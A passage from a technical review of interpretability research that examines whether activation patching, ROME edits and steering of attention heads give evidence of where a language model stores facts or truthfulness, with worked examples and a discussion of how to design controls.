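
$$(0, 0, 1) = (0, -0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)$$

Patching with only the second part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test the supposedly correct direction is also an illusion.

The result depends on the length of the second part, which Wu and colleagues leave shorter than 1. A patch along the same direction at length 1 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. This restores the whole effect, contrary to the prediction in a footnote of the reply that rescaling would make the loss larger. But rescaling doesn't fix the original example either. The network has only one output, so every direction that affects it has the same connected part apart from length, and the rescaled test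 also does not flag (1, 1, 0)/√2 as illusory. This network is therefore too simple to show whether the test can tell good directions from illusory ones.

Wu and colleagues' broader argument doesn't depend on the calculation. There is no reason to expect activations from real inputs to lie outside the null space of the next matrix, so a direction that describes them well will usually lie partly in it. The null space contains at least three quarters of the dimensions, so even a random direction has, on average, most of its squared length there, and a large disconnected part is normal. They think the patches reveal facts about the geometry of a network's representations and that it is a mistake to call them illusions.

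Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the roles in the three-value network depend on the choice of coordinates. After a suitable rotation, the illusory direction carries the input, and the other two directions become disconnected and dormant. They argue that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix two meaningfully different parts of the network, the MLP activations and the residual stream.

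Wu and colleagues also criticize the experiments. In the name task, the MLP patch reduced the logit difference by 46.7% but made the model give the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases. They regard this as a failure to find anything. The logit difference can exaggerate an effect. For example, if there are two possible names and a patch lowers the probability of the correct one from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half, but the correct name is still the more likely answer.

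Their objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on that same pair. Each direction only had to produce one known answer, and many directions could probably do that. A direction learned this way would be unlikely to work for other facts, so we can learn little from it about how the model represents cities in general.

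For editing, this objection supports the dormant-pathway account more than it undermines it. ROME also fits its change to one fact, so the direction it uses doesn't need to work for other facts. If many directions in many layers can produce a given answer, an edit can succeed without finding the direction the model normally uses.

### What the training objective adds

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives a more general reason why learned patches can have effects that the network doesn't normally produce. It compares each learned direction with a patch of the whole state at the same place. The whole-state patch isn't learned, so it shows how much the information there normally affects the answer.

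Let Δ be the change in the state between two inputs, and let *w* be the gradient of the answer, which shows how the answer responds to small changes in the state. If the changes are small, the effects of the two patches are approximately

$$\text{whole state: } w \cdot \Delta \qquad\qquad \text{direction } d\text{: } (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

The effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole state, so one direction can have a larger effect than the whole if the others have an opposite effect. Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and *w* = (0, 1). The inputs differ only along the first coordinate and the answer depends only on the second, so patching the whole state has no effect. But a patch along (1, 1)/√2, which again combines a disconnected direction with a dormant one, has an effect of (1/√2)(1/√2) = 0.5. The perpendicular direction, (1, −1)/√2, has an effect of −0.5, so the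 two cancel when the whole state changes.

Training tends to find such directions when the objective keeps rewarding larger effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Patching the whole of the last state before the output has exactly the same effect as changing the entire input. DAS with its usual objective exceeded that effect in 1,103 of 1,168 model-task combinations, and the median for each model was between 1.64 and 3 times the whole-state effect. When they changed only the objective, from maximizing the effect to matching the whole-state effect, the result was typically within about 3% of the target.

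In six smaller models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the answer even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, either alone or combined with patching a second part of the sentence. Freezing the attention weights removed about three quarters of DAS's summed effect at these 4,300 locations. Much of the effect therefore came from changes in how later layers attended to the sentence, rather than from information the patched state passed on.

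These results also complicate the contrast in the name task. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that the residual-stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues considered faithful to the model, also had a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% against 123.6%). A large effect from a learned direction, even one larger than the whole state's, therefore does not prove the direction right or wrong. The comparison only shows how much of the effect the network produces without help from the training objective.

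ROME's search for a new value has a similar objective, which is to raise the probability of the new answer. The search also has more freedom than a patch. A patch can only use differences between the activations of two real prompts, whereas ROME can use any output vector its search finds. It would be surprising if a search with this much freedom worked only in layers that already held the fact.

The analogy is limited because Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the residual stream and did not edit weights. Where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, DAS also had mostly small effects, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the entire input. Dormant directions that weak would usually not explain ROME's near-perfect rewrite scores in GPT-J. ROME would have to find better directions, write a much longer vector, or both.

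### What holds for editing

The dispute is mainly about how to interpret a patch, so much of the account of editing doesn't depend on which side is right. A rank-one edit adds *(b·x)a* to the layer's output, and in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL an intervention along a single direction closely reproduces ROME's effect on the edited prompt. Makelov and colleagues themselves say that using a dormant pathway is not a flaw in an edit, because an edit is meant to change the model. But a successful edit does not show that the layer had stored the fact.

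The edit needs activations that distinguish the subject from other subjects. A layer can have such activations without holding the fact to be changed. For example, the vector for "Gazi University" may differ from those for other universities many layers before the model retrieves the university's location.

It is less certain that successful edits outside the traced layers generally work through dormant pathways. The experiments show that edits can work this way, and the match with ROME makes the explanation plausible for GPT-2 XL. But the experiments don't show how much of an edit's success comes from a dormant pathway and how much from changing a part of the fact that the layer did hold. The null-space test can't separate the two, because a large null-space part is normal either way.

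### Separating the two explanations

The overriding and dormant-pathway hypotheses are compatible, and an edit may need both mechanisms. The dormant-pathway hypothesis explains how an edit can make a layer that normally contributes nothing about a location write a vector for "Glasgow". The overriding hypothesis explains why that vector outweighs the contributions of layers that still promote "Ankara". Both predict that edits will work in many layers, and neither requires the edited layer to have held the old fact.

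They differ in how much the strength of the edit should matter. To measure this, researchers could take many facts and find, at each layer, the shortest vector that makes the model prefer the new answer. They could then replace the other MLP layers' outputs at the last subject token with averages over many subjects, which would remove most of those layers' support for the old answer, and find the shortest vector again.

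If edits work mainly by overriding, a much shorter vector should now be enough. In the earlier example, the edit has to add a value below −4 to the first coordinate to make the total negative, but with the old contributions gone, any negative value would be enough. If the required length barely changes and is no greater than the length of the layer's normal output, the better explanation would be that the edit gains access to a dormant direction.

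The same measurement could also help choose a layer. If the overriding explanation is right, the best layer for a fact may be the one where the shortest vector changes the answer, because a shorter vector should disturb less of what the stream carries about the subject. That may not be the layer where tracing finds the largest effect, since tracing measures how much a layer's existing output helps recover the old answer, while the edit depends on how easily a new output can change it.

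## What a successful edit shows about where a fact is stored

Researchers often test a claim about where a model stores a fact by editing the model at that location. Hase and colleagues cite 14 earlier studies that did so, including one on "knowledge neurons". In that study, researchers amplified or suppressed the units they had linked to a fact and checked whether the model expressed the fact more or less strongly. But if edits also work in layers that don't hold the fact, such a test may provide very little evidence of where the fact is stored.

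### The missing premise

The reasoning behind these checks usually goes like this:

1. A localization method points to one part of the network.
2. Changing that part changes the model's behavior in the intended way.
3. Therefore, that part of the network stores the behavior.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises alone. It also requires, at minimum, that the same kind of change would have worked less well elsewhere.

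Bayes' rule shows how much depends on this premise. A successful edit changes the odds that a layer stores the fact as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{stored} \mid \text{success})}{P(\text{not stored} \mid \text{success})} = \frac{P(\text{stored})}{P(\text{not stored})} \times \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{stored})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{not stored})}$$

Suppose a layer has a 50% chance of storing a fact. If edits succeed 90% of the time in layers that store the fact and 10% of the time in layers that don't, one successful edit raises that probability to 90%. If the success rates are 99% and 96%, it raises the probability only to 51%. ROME's results in GPT-J are close to the second case, except in the last layer.

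A successful edit at the suggested location doesn't show whether edits work better where the localization is stronger, whether the edit had to be made at that location, or whether that location is the best one. Hase and colleagues raise all three questions. Someone who edited GPT-J only at the traced layer would have missed both the near-zero correlation between localization strength and edit success and ROME's success in other layers.

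The best layer to edit may not store the fact. Editing it might work best only because later layers respond more strongly to its output.

### Steering vectors at chosen and random heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the missing premise on a different behavior, truthfulness. They started from Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), an earlier method that makes a model more truthful by adding vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads as it generates text. Their model was Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model with 32 layers of 32 heads each, or 1,024 in total. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Each has several truthful and several false answers.

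To choose the heads, Wang and Veitch trained a probe on each head's output to predict whether the answer in the text was truthful. They kept the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. At each of these heads, ITI adds a steering vector to the output *o*:

$$o_h \;\rightarrow\; o_h + \alpha\, \sigma_h u_h$$

Here *u* points from the head's average output for false answers to its average output for truthful ones, *σ* is the standard deviation of the outputs along that direction, and *α* sets the strength of the intervention.

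Fine-tuned GPT models rated the model's answers for truthfulness and informativeness, and the score was the product of the two ratings. The informativeness rating matters because a model that always answers "I don't know" is truthful but useless.

A control experiment repeated the procedure with 16 random sets of 16 heads. The probed heads did significantly better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering the random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. In the original ITI experiments, steering all the heads made the model no more truthful than steering only the chosen ones. These results look like good evidence that the 16 heads encode truthfulness.

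However, the comparison is biased against the random heads, because the probe and the steering vector both come from the same activations. If a head's outputs for truthful and false answers are hard to tell apart, its probe will be inaccurate and its steering vector may be mostly noise. Editing the random heads might therefore have failed because the edits were bad, and better edits to the same heads might work.

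### Optimized edits

Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best edit at each set of heads. Their edit adds the following vector to the residual stream at each layer:

$$(a \cdot o)\sum_{h \in S} W_h b_h$$

In this formula, *o* contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, *S* is the set of chosen heads in that layer, and *W* with the subscript *h* is the matrix through which head *h* writes to the residual stream. Training finds the vectors *b*, which replace the steering vectors, and the vector *a*, which makes the strength of the edit depend on the input. The result is a rank-one change to the layer's attention output matrix, the same form as a ROME edit to an MLP layer.

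The training data consist of questions paired with a truthful answer *y⁺* and a false answer *y⁻*. With *p* for the model's probabilities before the edit and *p′* for those after it, training minimizes

$$\left[\log \frac{p'(y^+)/p(y^+)}{p'(y^-)/p(y^-)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2$$

summed over all pairs. This objective, called IPO, comes from research on training models to prefer some answers over others. The logarithm measures how much the edit has raised the odds of the truthful answer over the false one, and *τ* sets the target. With *τ* = 0.5 the target is a factor of about 2.7, and with *τ* = 0.1 it is a factor of about 148. Going past the target also increases the loss, which discourages the edit from changing the model more than necessary.

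Wang and Veitch first optimized an edit to all 1,024 heads. The edited model was truthful and informative on nearly all questions, and did far better than with steering vectors. Restricting the edit to the 16 probed heads worked about as well, but in many cases, restricting it to the same random sets of heads that had looked useless before did too.

Sixteen heads might be enough to control almost any behavior, so they also edited 24 random heads one at a time. For five of these, editing the single head worked as well as editing all heads, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If about one head in five is enough by itself, a random set of 16 will contain at least one such head about 98% of the time (1 − (19/24)¹⁶). Even if only one in ten is enough, the chance is 81%. The success of the random sets is therefore unsurprising.

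Wang and Veitch describe the edit to all heads as fine-tuning the entire model, but it changes only the attention output matrices and gives each a rank-one update. It involves about 262,000 trained numbers, compared with about 4,200 for the edit to a single head. Full fine-tuning might do slightly better than either edit, although there was little room for improvement.

### What the experiment leaves open

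The optimized edits are less local than they look. Wang and Veitch restricted where an edit writes, but its strength, *a·o*, can depend on every head in the layer. An edit at a random head might therefore use information about truthfulness from a probed head in the same layer. Wang and Veitch mention using a constant strength, which would rule this out, but they chose the more flexible version because it comes closer to the best possible edit. Their result shows that a successful edit at a head doesn't mean truthfulness is located there, but it doesn't show that the edit works without information from the other heads.

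The probed heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers. This advantage was smaller than with steering vectors. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may affect what the model "knows" more than what it writes. For example, a model that gives a truthful answer a probability of 0.002 and a false one 0.001 gets the multiple-choice question right but will usually write something else. They don't consider this rigorous evidence of localization either.

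The experiment concerns a general tendency to answer truthfully, and the edits changed attention heads. A single fact in an MLP layer could be more localized, but the evidence on facts is similar. ROME optimizes a new vector for each layer it edits, so ROME sweeps compare optimized edits at different locations, and edits succeed at many layers. When Lee and colleagues trained facts into known weights, changing random weights removed the facts about as well as changing the weights they were trained into.

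### Four meanings of "stored"

Part of the confusion comes from the word "stored", which can mean at least four things when we say a model has stored a fact, such as the location of Gazi University's headquarters in Ankara.

Saying that a fact is stored in a layer could mean that the information can be read from that layer's activations. Researchers check this by training a probe to predict, for example, a university's city from those activations. They need to test the probe on universities that weren't in its training data, because it could otherwise have memorized their cities. Guo and colleagues used probes this way to find the layers where athletes' sports become readable. But an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information.

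Saying that a fact is stored in a layer could also mean that the layer's activations carry the fact while the model recalls it. Causal tracing tests this. A large tracing effect shows that the layer's output contains useful information, but the layer may only be passing on what a lower layer retrieved, and its own weights might hold nothing about the fact.

A third possibility is that the model needs the layer's weights to produce the fact. To test this, researchers remove the layer's contribution and check whether the model still produces "Ankara". Representation zeroing is close to this test, because setting an MLP layer's output to zero at a token has the same effect there as setting the layer's down-projection to zero, apart from any bias terms.

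Finally, it could mean that changing the layer's weights can override the fact, for example by making the model answer "Glasgow". ROME, MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning test this.

These tests can disagree even in a simple network. Suppose layers 5 and 7 can each retrieve "Ankara" from the university's name. Layer 9 amplifies whatever location is in the residual stream, and without this amplification the location is too weak to affect the answer. Layer 12 normally does nothing with locations, but later layers can read what it writes.

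| Meaning of "stored" | Test | Layers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Probe the residual stream after the layer | 5, 7, 9, 12 |
| Carried during recall | Restore the layer's output after noise | 5, 7, 9 |
| Needed | Remove the layer's output | 9 |
| Changeable | Edit the layer's weights | 5, 7, 9, 12 |

Most people would say that layers 5 and 7 store the fact, since only their weights connect Gazi University with Ankara. None of the four tests identifies exactly these two layers. The removal test misses both, because either layer can supply the fact when the other is removed. It instead identifies a layer that holds no information about the university.

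In real models, a concept can be easy to read but hard to change, or the reverse. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) reports that a model can represent a concept such as anger well before researchers can steer the model to express it. By contrast, editing the five single heads in Wang and Veitch's experiment made the model truthful, although probes could not read truthfulness from them very accurately.

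Which meaning matters depends on the purpose. Correcting a wrong answer only requires finding weights that can be edited to change it. Deleting private information requires finding every set of weights that can still produce it. Wang and Veitch discuss a third purpose, monitoring a model's truthfulness by watching a few attention heads. Those heads must be necessary for truthfulness, because otherwise a change elsewhere could make the model untruthful without being detected.

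### Comparing locations fairly

The two papers that most directly criticize inferring storage from editing don't reject interventions altogether. Wang and Veitch accept that there may be useful notions of localization between the trivial claim that an edit at a location can change the behavior and the strong claim that the location is unique or at least necessary. But they see no useful sense in which a behavior is localized somewhere if editing a random location works just as well. Makelov and colleagues say that the illusion they identify doesn't make activation patching unfit for interpretability, and they describe what additional evidence would support a claim based on patching.

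An edit can therefore count as evidence of where a fact is stored if it clearly works better than edits at random locations. Each location needs its own optimized edit with the same number of trainable weights, and the random locations should resemble the one being tested in properties such as depth. Otherwise, the comparison may only show that early layers are easier to edit than late ones.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) gives an example of such a control, using removal instead of editing. In a model with 144 attention heads, the five that seemed most important for a copying task had a mean effect of 0.412 nats (a unit of log-probability) on new examples, compared with an average of 0.029 for randomly chosen heads. Four of the five were in the first two layers, so a second control used random heads from the same layers as the chosen ones, which raised the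 average to 0.051. None of the 1,000 random draws in either control matched the effect of the chosen heads.

Matching controls only by layer may not be enough. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compared chosen sets of attention heads with two kinds of random sets, in models that handle images and text. One kind matched the layers of the chosen heads, and the other also matched how much those heads attended to the image. Most of the chosen sets beat every random set of both kinds. One beat all the random sets matched on attention but not all those matched only on layer, so the conclusion about that set depended on the choice of control.

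The number of random locations also limits how strong the evidence can be. If the chosen location beats all *n* random ones, a test that uses only their ranking gives a p-value of

$$p = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

If a test ranks the chosen location against random ones, the smallest p-value it can give is about 0.05 with 20 random locations and 0.001 with 1,000. With Wang and Veitch's 16 random sets, the minimum would be about 0.06. Their much smaller p-value must therefore come from a test that makes stronger assumptions about the scores or uses several scores for each set. Either way, the p-value measures how unlikely the difference was to arise by chance and doesn't show whether the random heads got worse edits.

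### Specific effects

A location that stores one fact should affect that fact more than others. The copying experiment gave much weaker evidence of this selectivity than of an effect on copying. Removing the five heads affected copying 0.139 nats more than arithmetic, but the middle 90% of random draws ranged from −0.130 to 0.163, so a difference of that size was not unusual. The heads clearly matter for copying, but they may matter just as much for other tasks.

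Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, switched off the neurons that a localization method had identified for a memorized text and measured how much of the text the model could no longer reproduce. Even the successful methods identified neurons that were not specific to a single text. The neurons may still store the text, but the result is evidence against each text having its own neurons.

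Specificity also matters in what an edit changes besides the answer. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) describes edits that replace Einstein with Newton in Mamba models, which are an alternative to transformers. When asked for the scientist's first name, an edited model should answer "Isaac", but one steering method often made the models answer "Newton". The edit put the new name into the output, but the model wasn't using it to answer the question.

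Suppose an edit changes the location a model gives for Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. If the model then also outputs that the university is in Scotland, later layers are probably using the new location, which makes the edited layer a useful place to insert it. This doesn't show that "Ankara" originally came from that layer, because an edit there could supply "Glasgow" to later layers even if "Ankara" came from somewhere else.

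### Failed edits and removal tests

When edits nearly always succeed, a failure can be more informative than a success. In the earlier example with success rates of 99% and 96%, a failed edit lowers the probability that the layer stores the fact from 50% to 20%, while a successful one raises it by only about one percentage point. This assumes the edit had a fair chance of working, which is often hard to establish.

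A failed search might have missed an edit that works. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026), which looks for attention heads whose removal improves a model, notes that its method can miss heads that help only when removed together, because it tests heads one at a time before combining them. In one of the Mamba models, editing the recurrent state alone gave the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials, but editing the state and the residual stream together gave it in none. Someone who had tried only the combined edit might have concluded that the state was the wrong place to edit.

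A failed edit is stronger evidence that a fact isn't stored at a location if the same editor works elsewhere and a stronger search for an edit at that location also fails. Even then, the edit may fail for reasons unrelated to storage. For example, ROME fails in the last layer of GPT-J only because the edit comes so late in the model, and it would fail there whether or not the layer stored the fact.

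Removal tests tell us more about storage than editing tests do, because they remove something the model already has instead of adding something new. Their main weakness is redundancy. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that normally inactive components can take over when researchers remove another component. In the invented network above, only removing layers 5 and 7 together reveals their role. Removing layer 9 blocks every location, even one supplied in the prompt. Testing combinations of layers and checking what else the model loses would therefore help separate the layers that hold the fact from those that only process it.

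Researchers can also test a localization method without edits or removals, by training information into a known part of the model and checking whether the method finds it. Chang and colleagues did this with a small set of weights. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) did something similar with layers. It used a task with some wrong labels, which a model can learn only by memorizing them, and let training change only two layers, at the bottom, middle or top of the network. It then tested whether localization methods could identify those layers. In a 12-layer model, a layer picked at random would be one of the two one time in six. Researchers could test causal tracing the same way with facts, although facts learned in ordinary training may be spread more widely.

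### Support from the rest of the network

Makelov and colleagues show how other evidence can support an intervention. In the name-completion task, they examined which parts of the network write to and read from their residual-stream direction. The heads that normally direct the copying heads to the right name write to it. The copying heads can read a component with 91% of the direction's length, compared with about half for a random direction. The direction also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one those heads respond to most strongly, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They also examined how the direction behaves on ordinary web text.

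To make a comparable case for Gazi University, researchers would have to identify the weights that write "Ankara" at the last token of the university's name and the attention heads that later read it. They could then predict which edits will work and which will fail, and test those predictions.
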